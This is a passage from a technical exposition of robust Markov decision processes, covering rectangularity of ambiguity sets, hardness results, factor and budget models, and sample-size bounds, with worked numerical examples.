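Grand-Clément improves on this with a policy whose later actions depend on the first transition. On the first trip, the planner chooses between the two actions by a fair coin toss. If the trip reaches G, the chosen action was the right one, and if it reaches B, the other action was. The planner then takes the right action on every later trip. The first trip earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average and the later ones earn 0.81 × 4.74 = 3.84, so the policy guarantees 4.29. No policy can guarantee more because, averaged over the two kernels, every policy reaches G on the first trip with probability one half, and the later trips can't earn more than 3.84.

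The ambiguity set is s-rectangular because p affects only the transitions out of one state. But it is not convex, so the saddle-point theorem does not apply. The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 but not the other 1.92.

With the mixtures added, p can be anything between 0 and 1. Nature can then fix p = 1/2, so that both actions reach G half the time and every policy earns 2.37, with or without memory. The coin toss still guarantees 2.37, so it is now optimal and learning no longer improves on it.

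### Learning during deployment

The learning policy is still a good choice over the larger set. After the first trip it reaches G with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half, so its guarantee is also 2.37. If p = 0.9, it earns 3.60 and the coin toss earns 2.37. The worst-case criterion ranks the two policies equally, although the learning policy does at least as well for every fixed p. A planner who chooses the stationary coin toss because memory can't raise the guarantee may give up a lot of reward.

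But learning depends on the environment staying the same. Suppose nature can choose p again at every visit to the start. After the first trip, the learning policy's action is predictable, so nature sends the policy to B every time and it earns only 0.45. The coin toss is unpredictable and still earns 2.37.

| What nature may do | Coin toss at every visit | Learning policy | Best guarantee of any policy |
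|---|---|---|---|
| Fix p at 0 or 1 | 2.37 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Fix p anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Choose p at each visit, before the action | 2.37 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| Choose p at each visit, after the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner should therefore let a policy adapt after deployment if there is good reason to think the unknown probabilities are constant. For a fixed nature and a non-convex set, Wang and colleagues propose a history-dependent policy built on standard model-based learning methods. They prove that it approaches the best possible performance as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows. The example suggests why, since the uncertain first trip reduces the return by 0.45 out of 4.74 when γ = 0.9, but by about 0.5 out of 49.7 when γ = 0.99.

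### How an adaptive nature removes coupling

When nature chooses after seeing the state, only that state's block of the kernel it picks matters. In the next period it can take another state's block from a different kernel, so over time it can combine blocks freely, which amounts to choosing a kernel from the s-rectangular hull. If nature also sees the action, it can combine single rows, which gives it the whole sa-rectangular hull.

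Grand-Clément proves that, for any compact ambiguity set, a stationary policy's worst return against an adaptive nature equals its worst return over fixed kernels in the corresponding hull. Some stationary policy is also optimal, even if the set is not convex, because the planner cannot reliably predict nature's next choice from what it learns about past ones.

The worst-case return over the hull can be far lower than over the original set. In one of his examples there are two states and one action, and the reward is 1 whenever the process stays in its current state. Each kernel in the set sends the process to the first state with the same probability q from both states. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state, the lowest return a fixed nature can force is 4.99, at q ≈ 0.47. An adaptive nature always sends the process to the other state, so the return is 0. Only the hull contains a kernel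 that does this. A modeller therefore gains nothing by linking the errors in different states if the environment can adapt in this way.

Links between transition probabilities in different states still restrict nature to some extent if it must choose the whole kernel before seeing the current state. Nature must then act on its beliefs about that state, as in a partially observable MDP, and the planner may need a policy that changes over time. In an example from Grand-Clément with γ = 1/2, the best stationary policy guarantees a value of 0.3, while taking a₁ with probability 5/8 in the first period and 1/2 afterwards guarantees 0.3125.

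### A Bellman equation without rectangularity

Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, start from the game instead of the fixed-kernel problem. The horizon is finite. At each step t, both players know the state and everything that has happened, including nature's earlier choices. The planner picks action probabilities and nature picks a kernel from a closed set 𝒫ₜ. In terms of rewards, and without discounting, the value of the game satisfies

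vₜ(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over P in 𝒫ₜ of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

This equation does not require 𝒫ₜ to be rectangular, because nature moves separately in each state, and its choice in one does not restrict its choice in another.

Rectangularity matters for what Li and Shapiro call the static formulation, in which nature commits to its kernels before the process starts. This commitment limits nature's options, so the static value is at least the value of the game. The two are equal if, for every policy, the worst blocks for each state together form a kernel in 𝒫ₜ, as they always do when 𝒫ₜ is s-rectangular. When the values are equal, the static problem has the same Bellman equation as the game.

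Li and Shapiro give a condition for this equivalence that covers all the main rectangular classes, including r-rectangular sets, which link different states. In an r-rectangular set, every row is a known mixture of a few unknown next-state distributions, called factors, and nature chooses each factor from its own set. If the rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst choice of each factor is the one with the lowest expected future value, whichever state the process is in, so the same factors give the worst block for every state. Li and Shapiro also show how to rewrite any r-rectangular problem as an s-rectangular one.

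### When the order of moves does not matter

Strong duality means that the planner loses nothing by committing first. It fails in the three-state example if nature can choose only p = 0 or p = 1, with a new choice at each visit. The planner guarantees 2.37 by committing first, but would earn 4.74 if nature had to reveal p before the planner acted. If nature can also choose mixtures of the two, it can reveal p = 1/2 and still hold the planner to 2.37, so the order doesn't matter.

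The whole game has the same value whichever player chooses first if the one-step problem does, in every state and at every step. Li and Shapiro use Sion's minimax theorem to establish this one-step equality, so it is enough for 𝒫ₜ to be convex, whether or not it is rectangular. It is also enough for a single block to be the worst one for every action at once, as in any compact sa-rectangular set.

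### The contrast with optimal control

Li and Shapiro see an essential difference between robust MDPs and robust optimal control. In an MDP, each action has its own row of transition probabilities, so the ambiguity set can allow a different error for each action. In optimal control, the next state is a known function of the state, the control and a random disturbance, and the planner is unsure of the disturbance's distribution. Nature's choice of that distribution applies to every control. Rewriting such a problem as an MDP therefore gives an ambiguity set that is s-rectangular but usually not sa-rectangular.

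Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shop's inventory. A natural model lets the distribution of demand depend on the stock but not on today's order, which customers don't know about. An sa-rectangular set would let nature choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one.

Suppose the shop starts each day with no stock and can order 1 or 3 units. Demand is also 1 or 3, with unknown probabilities, and each unit of difference between order and demand costs 1. If nature sets the probabilities before it sees the order, a coin toss between the two orders keeps the expected cost at 1. If nature sees the order first, the cost is 2 whatever the shop does. An sa-rectangular model would therefore double the shop's estimate of its worst-case cost.

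A shop that does not randomise also faces a worst case of 2, because nature knows its policy. But if it can also order 2 units, that order costs 1 at either level of demand, so the shop does not need to randomise. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) generalises the first point by showing that when the planner may randomise, duality holds without a convex set of controls or any assumptions on the transition function.

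### Which players have a Bellman equation

Wang and colleagues let the planner and nature each use the full history, the time and current state, or the current state alone. Depending on the shape of the ambiguity set, nature also sees the action's row. The nine pairings of planner and nature, combined with different ambiguity sets and with planners who may or may not randomise, give 36 cases. The robust Bellman equation holds in 31, and their counterexamples cover the other five.

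With an sa-rectangular set it holds for every pairing. With an s-rectangular set the conditions are as follows.

| Planner uses | Nature uses history | Nature uses time and state | Nature is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | always | if the planner can randomise | if the planner can randomise and the set is convex |
| Time and state | always | always | if the planner can randomise and the set is convex |
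| State alone | always | always | always |

The equation holds whenever nature has at least as much memory as the planner. In the bottom right-hand case, however, it gives the best stationary policy, which may not be the best overall. In the three-state example with p fixed at 0 or 1, the equation gives a value of 2.37, but the planner could guarantee 4.29 by using memory.

In the middle case of the top row, nature must write down a timetable of values of p, each 0 or 1, before the process starts. If it drew the timetable by tossing fair coins, every policy would earn 2.37 on average. So for any policy, there is at least one timetable under which the planner earns 2.37 or less, and memory does not help even though the set is not convex.

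A planner who may not randomise can sometimes use memory instead. Suppose the process passes through a "heads" or a "tails" state, with equal probability, on its way back to the start. The planner can remember which state it was and take a₁ after heads and a₂ after tails. Nature fixed its schedule before the toss, so the policy reaches G on half of these trips on average. The Bellman equation for deterministic choices gives 0 because it assumes that nature can predict the action.

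Wang and colleagues relate these failures to the planner's ability to learn about nature, and build their counterexamples by treating the planner as a learner. They also prove that the robust Bellman equation holds whatever information the two players have, provided that exchanging the maximum and minimum in the equation leaves its solution unchanged.

### Turn-based and simultaneous games

Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In the zero-sum version, two players with opposite interests choose actions in each state, and their choices determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Satia and Lave already noticed the resemblance to robust MDPs.

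An sa-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a turn-based game. Grand-Clément builds it by adding a state for every pair (s, a). The planner moves at s and picks a, then nature moves at (s, a) and picks the transition probabilities. Each original period takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is √γ, and the rewards are rescaled accordingly. Nature sees the action before it moves, so the planner gains nothing by randomising.

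A convex s-rectangular set corresponds to a game in which the players move simultaneously. At the start of the three-state example, they play matching pennies. The planner picks an action, nature picks p = 0 or p = 1, and the planner reaches G if the two match, so both players want to be unpredictable. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) makes the role of convexity explicit by giving nature the extreme points of the ambiguity set as its actions, so that its randomised strategies correspond to the other members of the set. In the example, choosing p = 1/2 is the same as tossing a coin between 0 and 1.

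In such a game, knowing nature's equilibrium kernel is not enough to find a robust policy. At p = 1/2, always taking a₁ is a best reply, but it guarantees nothing if p may be 0. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) draws a similar contrast between r-rectangular sets, where the optimal policy and the worst kernel form an equilibrium in which the planner need not randomise, and some s-rectangular sets, where every optimal policy is randomised.

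The correspondence is not exact. Players in a stochastic game see each other's past moves, whereas the planner in a robust MDP sees states and actions but never the kernel, and a fixed nature cannot react to anything. This makes no difference with discounting, since both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, but it can matter for the long-run average reward. Mertens and Neyman's theorem shows that finite simultaneous games have a value, but the players may need to react to each other's past moves to achieve it, so the theorem does not carry over directly to a fixed nature. The theory of turn-based games does carry over if the sa-rectangular set is finite, and it gives a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for the average reward.

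### Distributions over kernels

Nature can also choose a probability distribution over kernels. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the uncertain parameters as random variables whose distribution is unknown. This lets a planner express the belief that some kernels are more likely than others, for example after estimating one kernel from each of several hospitals.

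In Xu and Mannor's model, as Grand-Clément presents it, nature draws a new kernel in every period, independently of earlier draws, and the planner doesn't see it. Nature picks the distribution of each state's block separately. Drawing a kernel and then a next state from it gives the same probabilities as drawing the next state from the mean kernel, and the draw carries no information about later periods. So the return depends on the distribution only through its mean, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP over the set of possible mean kernels. That set is s-rectangular. If it is also compact and convex, a stationary policy is optimal, whether nature keeps one distribution or changes it from period to period.

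This reduction limits what the extra layer of probability can add. Suppose the planner surrounds the estimates from several hospitals with a Wasserstein ball of radius α, measuring the distance between kernels with a norm. By the triangle inequality, the mean kernel of every distribution in the ball lies within α of the average estimate. The planner is therefore no more cautious than if it had used a ball of radius α around that average, however much the hospitals disagree.

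Drawing the kernel once and keeping it is a different problem from redrawing it at each visit. In the three-state example, let p be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If nature redraws p at each visit, every policy earns 2.37, as if p were 1/2. If nature draws p once, the learning policy earns 4.29, because the first transition reveals all the later ones, while always taking a₁ still earns 2.37 on average.

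The choice between the two models depends on how long the unknown factor lasts. Fresh draws suit conditions that change from day to day. If the unknown is a patient's lasting response to a drug, fresh draws wrongly remove the benefit of watching how the first dose works. A single draw keeps that benefit, but Grand-Clément notes that the resulting problem is intractable in general, even with only two possible kernels whose probabilities are known.

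## Counterexamples and hardness proofs: what is lost without rectangularity

A single unknown fact often governs many transition probabilities. Suppose a clinic models a chronic disease in ten stages and does not know how much a drug slows its progression. If the drug works equally well in every stage, the only unknown is one number. An s-rectangular set lets that number vary independently across stages, so the clinic also guards against a drug that works in the third stage, fails in the fourth and works again in the fifth. A coupled set, which links the transition probabilities of different states, excludes such kernels and can guarantee a higher return. However, the Bellman equation then no longer holds in general, and even the worst-case return of a single policy can be very hard to compute.

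### How much a product set adds

Coupling also makes sense when the errors in different states have separate causes, because they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball around the whole kernel with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The ball fills a share of the rectangular set that shrinks exponentially with the number of states. Similarly, the largest ball that fits inside a ten-dimensional cube takes up about 0.25 per cent of its volume, and most of the rest lies near the corners, where every error is large.

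Comparing the two sets by volume exaggerates the difference, because the guarantee depends only on the worst kernel. Suppose n rows of the kernel affect the return equally and the squares of their errors may sum to at most β². If the errors are small, their effects on the return roughly add up. The ball then allows an error of β/√n in every row at once, for a total of β√n, while the rectangular set allows β in every row, for a total of nβ. With 100 rows, the rectangular set overstates the worst loss about tenfold.

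### No policy that is best from every start

An example from Grand-Clément shows how coupling leads to a conflict between starting states. The problem lasts one period, and the same unknown probability p in [0, 1] affects two states. In state s₀, the only sensible action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. In state s₁, the planner can decline a bet and receive 0, or accept it and receive 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.

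A planner who is sure to start in s₁ should always decline, because the bet loses for certain if p = 0. Now let a fair coin decide between s₀ and s₁, and let b be the probability of accepting the bet in s₁. The expected reward is

½(1 − p) + ½b(2p − 1),

which equals (1 − b)/2 at p = 0 and b/2 at p = 1. The best choice is b = 1/2, which guarantees 0.25. Always declining guarantees nothing, since p may be 1. But a planner who starts in s₁ for certain and accepts half the time may lose 0.5 on average. The best probability of declining is therefore 1 from one start and 1/2 from the other, so no policy is best for both.

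The bet is worth taking under the random start because it acts as insurance, winning when p is high, which is when the return from s₀ is low. Grand-Clément shows that for any ambiguity set, some policy is best from every fixed starting state, and here that policy declines the bet. The conflict appears only when the starting state is random.

The coin toss can also take place within a longer problem, at an added initial state. The planner can still guarantee 0.25, before discounting. Working backwards, the Bellman equation gives a worst-case value of 0 in both s₀ and s₁, and therefore 0 at the start, because it uses p = 1 in one state and p = 0 in the other. A planner who reaches s₁ and recalculates would also drop the plan to bet. A similar reversal occurs under static CVaR, which corresponds to a coupled set over trajectories.

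The Bellman equation assigns each state a single value, but a coupled set may not determine one. If the planner accepts the bet half the time, the value under the random start is 0.25 for every p, so every p is a worst case. Yet the value of s₁ is p − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 across these worst cases. With a compact s-rectangular set, some worst-case kernel minimizes the value of every state at once, and the Bellman equation gives the values under that kernel.

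### Evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

Finding the worst kernel for a fixed stationary policy means solving an ordinary MDP if the ambiguity set is s-rectangular, but it can be NP-hard if the set couples transitions across states. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

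Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and co-authors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The problem is to decide whether a directed graph has a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. The proof builds a robust MDP with one state for each of the n vertices and only one action, so the planner has nothing to decide. The process starts at a vertex s₀, and the reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Nature may choose any transition matrix that uses only edges of the graph and is doubly stochastic, meaning that each row and each column sums to one. The column condition couples the states, because the probabilities of moving into a vertex from all vertices, including itself, must sum to one.

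Let τ be the number of periods until the process next returns to s₀. The process starts afresh at each return, so its discounted return R satisfies R = 1 + E[γ^τ] R, and therefore

R = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

Nature chooses transitions to keep the process away from s₀ for as long as possible. Under a doubly stochastic matrix, the process spends equal time in the long run in all the states it can reach from s₀. There are at most n of these, so the mean of τ is at most n. Since γ^τ is convex in τ, its mean is at least γ raised to the mean of τ, and hence at least γⁿ. The return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this bound only if the process always takes exactly n periods to come back to s₀.

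If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, nature can send the process round it and attain the bound. Conversely, if some matrix in the set attains the bound, then by Birkhoff's theorem it is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which gives every vertex a single successor. Following the successors from s₀ in one of these permutation matrices gives a route whose every step has positive probability under the original matrix. If the route returned to s₀ in fewer than n steps, the process could too, and the original matrix would not attain the bound. The route therefore takes n steps to return, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle.

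A program that decides whether the worst return is at most 1/(1 − γⁿ) therefore also decides whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. With four vertices and γ = 0.9, the worst return is 2.91 if the graph has such a cycle. If the graph consists only of a triangle through s₀ and a fourth vertex with a loop to itself, it is 3.69.

The problem is hard because the condition on columns couples nature's choices at different vertices. Without it, the set would be s-rectangular, and nature could choose each vertex's successor separately with an ordinary Bellman equation. Convexity does not remove the hardness, because the doubly stochastic matrices form a convex set with a short description. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem had earlier used a different reduction, from integer programming, to show that the problem is hard for general convex sets. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and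 Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), which studies sets defined by linear inequalities, describes the same trade-off, in which weaker rectangularity makes the robust return less conservative but the problems harder.

The proof requires an unknown probability for every edge of the graph. If all the uncertainty comes from a single parameter, as with the clinic's drug, the planner can compute a policy's return for a fine grid of parameter values and take the lowest return. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of parameters, so this is practical for two or three but not for fifty.

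The best policy may also need memory, which makes it harder to find. Grand-Clément points out that a planner can get within any ε of the optimum by using memory for a limited number of periods and then following any stationary policy. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, 44 periods are enough. But even with three states and two actions, there are more than 10³³ possible histories by then, so this result does not give a usable algorithm.

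### Which sets keep the Bellman equation

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that no coupled set can be designed for which the Bellman equation works in full generality. In Grand-Clément's version of the theorem, the ambiguity set is compact, and the Bellman equation gives the best guarantee over its convex hull for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the convex hull is s-rectangular.

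The proof depends on a property called simultaneous solvability. Give every transition a weight U(s, a, s′), and for each state consider the sum

Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s, a, s′)

over all actions and next states. The property requires that, whatever the weights, some kernel in the set minimises this sum in every state at once. The betting example lacks the property, because s₀ is worst at p = 1 and the bet is worst at p = 0.

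To show that the Bellman equation implies this property, we set γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. We start from the weights U and subtract a constant for each state and action, chosen so that an equal mixture of all actions is optimal in each state's one-step problem. Such constants exist because the worst-case reward is concave in the action probabilities. Subtracting them does not change which kernels are worst for the equal mixture.

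Suppose the process starts in each state with equal probability. The Bellman equation then gives the average of the states' separate minimum values. The true worst case is the lowest average value under any single kernel. If no kernel attained all the separate minima at once, the true worst case would be strictly higher than the Bellman value, and the planner could guarantee more than that value.

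We still have to show that simultaneous solvability makes the convex hull s-rectangular. Suppose the s-rectangular hull contained a kernel outside the convex hull. A hyperplane would separate that kernel from the convex hull, so some weighted sum over all transitions would be lower at the kernel than anywhere in the convex hull. But this weighted sum is a sum of one term per state, and by simultaneous solvability, one kernel in the original set minimises every term. No kernel in the s-rectangular hull can give a lower sum, which is a contradiction.

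The theorem's condition applies to the convex hull of the ambiguity set, not to the set itself. With two states and one action, each kernel can be described by its two probabilities of moving to the first state. The set of four kernels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) is s-rectangular. Adding (½, ½) makes it non-rectangular, because a rectangular set containing these five kernels would also contain (0, ½). But simultaneous solvability still holds, because the new kernel is an average of the others and so is never the only minimiser of a weighted sum.

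By a parallel theorem, the simpler Bellman equation that chooses one action in each state holds for all rewards, starting conditions and discount factors if and only if the convex hull of the ambiguity set is sa-rectangular.

Grand-Clément also presents a 2026 result by Benyamine and colleagues, which concerns policies instead of equations. If there are at least two states and two actions, a compact, convex ambiguity set is s-rectangular exactly when, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is best from every starting distribution. If that policy must also be deterministic, the set's convex hull must be sa-rectangular, but the set itself need not be convex.

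The proof generalises the betting example. If the set is not s-rectangular, the worst kernel under a random start can differ, in some state, from the worst kernel when the process starts in that state. A fixed-point argument gives rewards for which any policy that is best from every start uses every action, and so must be indifferent between the actions under both worst kernels. This requires two lists of numbers, one from each kernel, to be proportional to the same action probabilities, but the weights are chosen so that the lists are not proportional to each other.

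The condition of two actions is necessary because with only one action, as in the Hamiltonian cycle proof, there is only one policy, and it is best from every start. Computing that policy's worst-case return is still NP-hard.

These theorems require good behaviour for all rewards, and their proofs use γ = 0 and rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depended only on the current state and action, the transition probabilities would not affect the return at γ = 0, and the proofs would fail. A modeller can therefore avoid the theorems by restricting the rewards. Other ways are to add information to the state or to do without a Bellman equation.

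### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* takes the first route with r-rectangular sets, which build every row from r shared factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), summed over i from 1 to r.

Only the factors wᵢ are unknown, since the weights uᵢ(s, a) are given. Each transition can be pictured as drawing a factor with probabilities uᵢ(s, a), then drawing the next state from that factor. In the clinic's model, the factors might be a few typical courses of the disease, with known weights for each stage and treatment. Any ambiguity set fits this formula if every row has its own factor and nature may choose the factors jointly, so the restriction is that nature must choose them separately.

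The model assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, which ensures that the same choice of factors is worst for every state. Goyal and Grand-Clément prove that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal and that value iteration finds it. In later notes, Grand-Clément explains this result by adding a state for each factor. The process moves from a state to a factor with known probabilities, and from there to the next state. Only the probabilities of the second move are uncertain, and nature chooses them separately for each factor, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular.

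Without the restriction on rewards, problems arise even when r = 1. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the process goes to the first with probability p, whatever the current state and action. Action a₁ gives a reward of 0 if the process stays in its current state and −1 if it moves. Action a₂ gives −1 if it stays and 1 if it moves. The best stationary policy takes a₁ with probability 2/3 in both states, and its expected reward is −1/3 per period for every p.

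A planner with memory can do this for two periods and then use the state observed in the second period as evidence about p. If that was the first state, the planner bets from then on that the process will usually be in the first state. Otherwise it bets on the second. This gives −p(1 − p) per period on average, which is at least −1/4. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee rises from −3.33 to −2.66.

Evaluating a fixed policy is also NP-hard for r = 1 if the rewards depend on the next state. The proof uses the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. Nature chooses one distribution over vertices, and the process draws a new vertex from it in every period. The reward is 0 if two successive vertices are joined and 1 otherwise, including when they are the same vertex. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus shows that nature minimizes the return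 by spreading the probability evenly over a largest clique. The reward is then 1 only when the same vertex is drawn twice in a row, which has probability 1/ω if the clique has ω vertices. The worst return therefore determines the size of the largest clique.

Recording the last transition in the state would make the reward depend on the current state alone, as the restriction requires. But it would destroy the factor structure, because the same factor would have to lead to different recorded states from different starting points.

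Even where the factor model works, its coupling does not change the worst-case return of any stationary policy when rewards are of the permitted kind. That return is the same over an r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular hull. The earlier example, in which nature could force a return of 4.99 over the original set but 0 over the hull, also has r = 1 and is an exception only because it rewards the process for staying in its current state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets* concludes that the equivalence undermines the practical need for the known non-rectangular models.

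Goyal and Grand-Clément nevertheless report less conservative policies from factor sets than from s-rectangular sets. The two findings are compatible because the s-rectangular sets in that comparison cannot have been the hulls of the factor sets. The benefit comes from how the factors limit each row. A modeller with a good factor model can therefore compute the possible range of each row and solve the resulting sa-rectangular problem without losing anything.

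Some extensions of this idea let nature choose the weights as well as the factors, provided it chooses each row's weights separately. Others use a factor model for some states and s-rectangular uncertainty for the rest. Li and Shapiro construct a class of sr-rectangular sets that strictly contains the sa-, s- and r-rectangular ones, and derive a Bellman equation and strong duality for it. But the equation cannot hold for every set in the class and all rewards, because the class includes the r-rectangular sets.

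### Budgets for the number of deviations

A different kind of coupling limits how often things go wrong. In the model known as "lightning does not strike twice", the process follows the nominal kernel P⁰ except for at most k transitions. At each exception, nature sees the action and picks any row from 𝒫ₛₐ. If the planner can observe how many exceptions remain, that number j can be part of the state, and the value satisfies

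vⱼ(s) = max over a of the smaller of

- Σ P⁰(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γvⱼ(s′) ], and
- min over P(s, a) in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γvⱼ₋₁(s′) ].

The first line applies if nature does not use an exception, and the second if it does. When j = 0, only the first line remains.

In the earlier three-state example with separate ranges, action a₁ reaches the good state with nominal probability 0.6 and worst-case probability 0.3. For a₂, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.45. With γ = 0.9, the values at the start are as follows.

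| Exceptions left | Best action | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₁ | 2.84 |
| 1 | a₁ | 2.57 |
| 2 | a₂ | 2.37 |
| 3 | a₂ | 2.32 |
| No limit | a₂ | 2.13 |

The planner still risks a₁ when one exception is left, but switches to a₂ when two are left. Nature then does best never to use them, because using one would lower the chance of success by only 0.05 and would let the planner return to a₁. Under a rectangular set, every visit is an exception, so the guarantee is lower than every finite-budget guarantee in the table.

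The optimal policy is not stationary on the original states, since the best action depends on j. The converse theorems do not apply to this model because they concern a Bellman equation on the original states. Tracking j adds little computation, since it requires only k + 1 copies of each original state, but the planner must be able to count the exceptions. A planner who sees only the next state usually cannot tell an exception from bad luck. Counting is more realistic when an exception has a visible cause, such as a power failure.

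Mannor and co-authors generalised this model in 2016 to k-rectangular sets. Suppose the planner learns the transition probabilities of some states, which may narrow the possibilities for the others. The set is k-rectangular if, across everything the planner could learn, at most k different sets of possibilities can remain for the other states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning about one state doesn't narrow the possibilities for another. A budget of three exceptions has k = 4, because only the number of exceptions left matters, and it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If two states share a parameter that is either 0 or 1, then k = 3, because the planner may know that it is 0, know that it is 1, or not know its value. If the parameter can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite k is enough.

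The planner adds the current answer to the state and solves the enlarged problem by dynamic programming, with at most k copies of each state. But for a union of ten s-rectangular sets, the answer can depend on which of the ten are still possible, so k may be as high as 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. The method also assumes a finite horizon in which the process visits each state at most once, and the planner must see the true transition probabilities of each state after leaving it. Grand-Clément considers this last requirement an important limitation.

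The coupling also applies only along a single trajectory. In the betting example, the process visits either s₀ or s₁ but never both, so nature can choose p after the coin toss, setting p = 1 in s₀ or p = 0 in s₁, without violating the coupling. The guarantee drops to 0, as it does with the hull, and the bet is no longer worth taking.

### Balls around the whole kernel

Kumar and colleagues keep nature's commitment to one kernel and do without a Bellman equation for the coupled problem. Their ambiguity set is the ball of kernels P with ‖P − P⁰‖ₚ ≤ β, where the p-norm covers all the entries at once. This ball is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular balls, one for each way to divide the total radius among the rows. For any given division, a worst kernel has the simple form

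P(s′ | s, a) = P⁰(s′ | s, a) − b(s, a) k(s′).

Nature therefore shifts probability between next states in the same direction k in every row, and b determines how far it shifts each row. With 100 states and 10 actions, the kernel has 100,000 entries, but b and k together have only 1,100. For a fixed policy, the loss compared with the nominal return is

γ × max over b and k of ⟨k, v⟩⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩),

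where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the sum of products. Here v contains the nominal values, d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and v_b is the policy's value if b were the reward. Nature gains most by moving probability from the best next states to the worst ones, in the rows that the policy uses most.

In an example with two states, one action and γ = 0.9, the next state is equally likely to be either one, and the reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. If both starting states are equally likely, the nominal return is 5. Under the 2-norm, a radius of 0.141 lets nature shift a probability of 0.1 if it uses the whole radius on one row. If nature divides the radius equally, then b = 0.1 in both rows, k = (0.707, −0.707) and the loss is 0.9 × 0.707 × 1 = 0.64. The return is then 4.36, and no other division lowers it noticeably. The rectangular hull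 lets nature shift 0.1 in both rows at once, which lowers the return to 4.10.

The formula does not yet give an efficient algorithm, because maximising over b and k is still not a convex problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that the hardness proof by reduction from integer programming needs many linear constraints, whereas their set has only one constraint, a bound on the norm. They conclude that the problem is "potentially tractable", but a different proof might still show that it is hard.

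Their assumption about the radius is also restrictive. It must be small enough that no entry of any kernel in the ball becomes negative, which is impossible if some nominal probability is zero. Many practical models have such zeros. For example, a patient usually can't jump from the first stage of a disease to the last in one week.

### Approximate methods

Without an efficient exact method, a planner can search for a bad kernel by local improvement. The Frank–Wolfe method makes a linear approximation of the return near the current kernel, finds the kernel in the set that minimises it and moves part of the way there. For the doubly stochastic matrices in the hardness proof, each step requires solving only an easy assignment problem, but the search may reach only a local minimum, a kernel that is worst among its neighbours. Veeravalli and colleagues report that Li and co-authors (2026) proved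 a convergence guarantee for such a method on non-rectangular sets, with an additional factor in the rate. Other methods add random noise, which can help the search escape a local minimum.

The planner has to improve the policy as well as find the worst kernel. Kumar and colleagues cite a guarantee that policy gradient improves the policy if given the worst kernel, but the guarantee relied on the gradient-dominance claim that Kitamura and colleagues have since refuted.

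A planner can still bound the error for any particular policy. The policy's return under any kernel that a search finds in the coupled set is an upper bound on its worst-case return, because a worse kernel may exist. The rectangular hull gives a lower bound, which is easy to compute. In the two-state example, these bounds are 4.36 and 4.10. If the gap is small, the planner can use the hull's guarantee and ignore the coupling. If it is large, the planner has reason to search further or look for a factor model.

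## Sample-size theorems: how much data a robust policy needs

The sample size determines how large an ambiguity set must be if it has to contain the true kernel. If the planner has already fixed the radius by judgement, the sample size instead determines how close the computed policy comes to the best robust policy for that radius.

### From coverage to a guarantee

If the ambiguity set contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − β, the planner's chosen policy achieves at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. To prove this for an sa-rectangular set, let v be the policy's worst-case value function. When the set contains the true kernel, the worst-case expectation of v at the next state is at most its expectation under the true kernel, so updating v once under the true kernel gives at least v. Further updates never lower the values, and they converge to the policy's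 true value function, which is therefore at least v in every state.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, observe that the proof only needs the worst expected next value over the set to be no greater than the true one for the single function v. This can hold even when the true row lies outside the set, so the proof doesn't require coverage.

### Working out an L1 radius

The L1 distance between two rows, Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of an event in n samples exceeds its true probability by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). There are 2^S events for S next states, and SA rows for A actions. Setting t = ψ/2 and adding up the probabilities, the chance that any row is off by more than ψ is at most SA × 2^S × e^(−nψ²/2). Setting this equal to β gives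 the radius

ψ = √( (2/n) log(SA × 2^S / β) ).

With 10 states, 4 actions, 1,000 samples per state-action pair and β = 0.05, the logarithm is 13.6 and the radius is 0.165. Nature can then move up to 0.0825 of the probability mass in every row.

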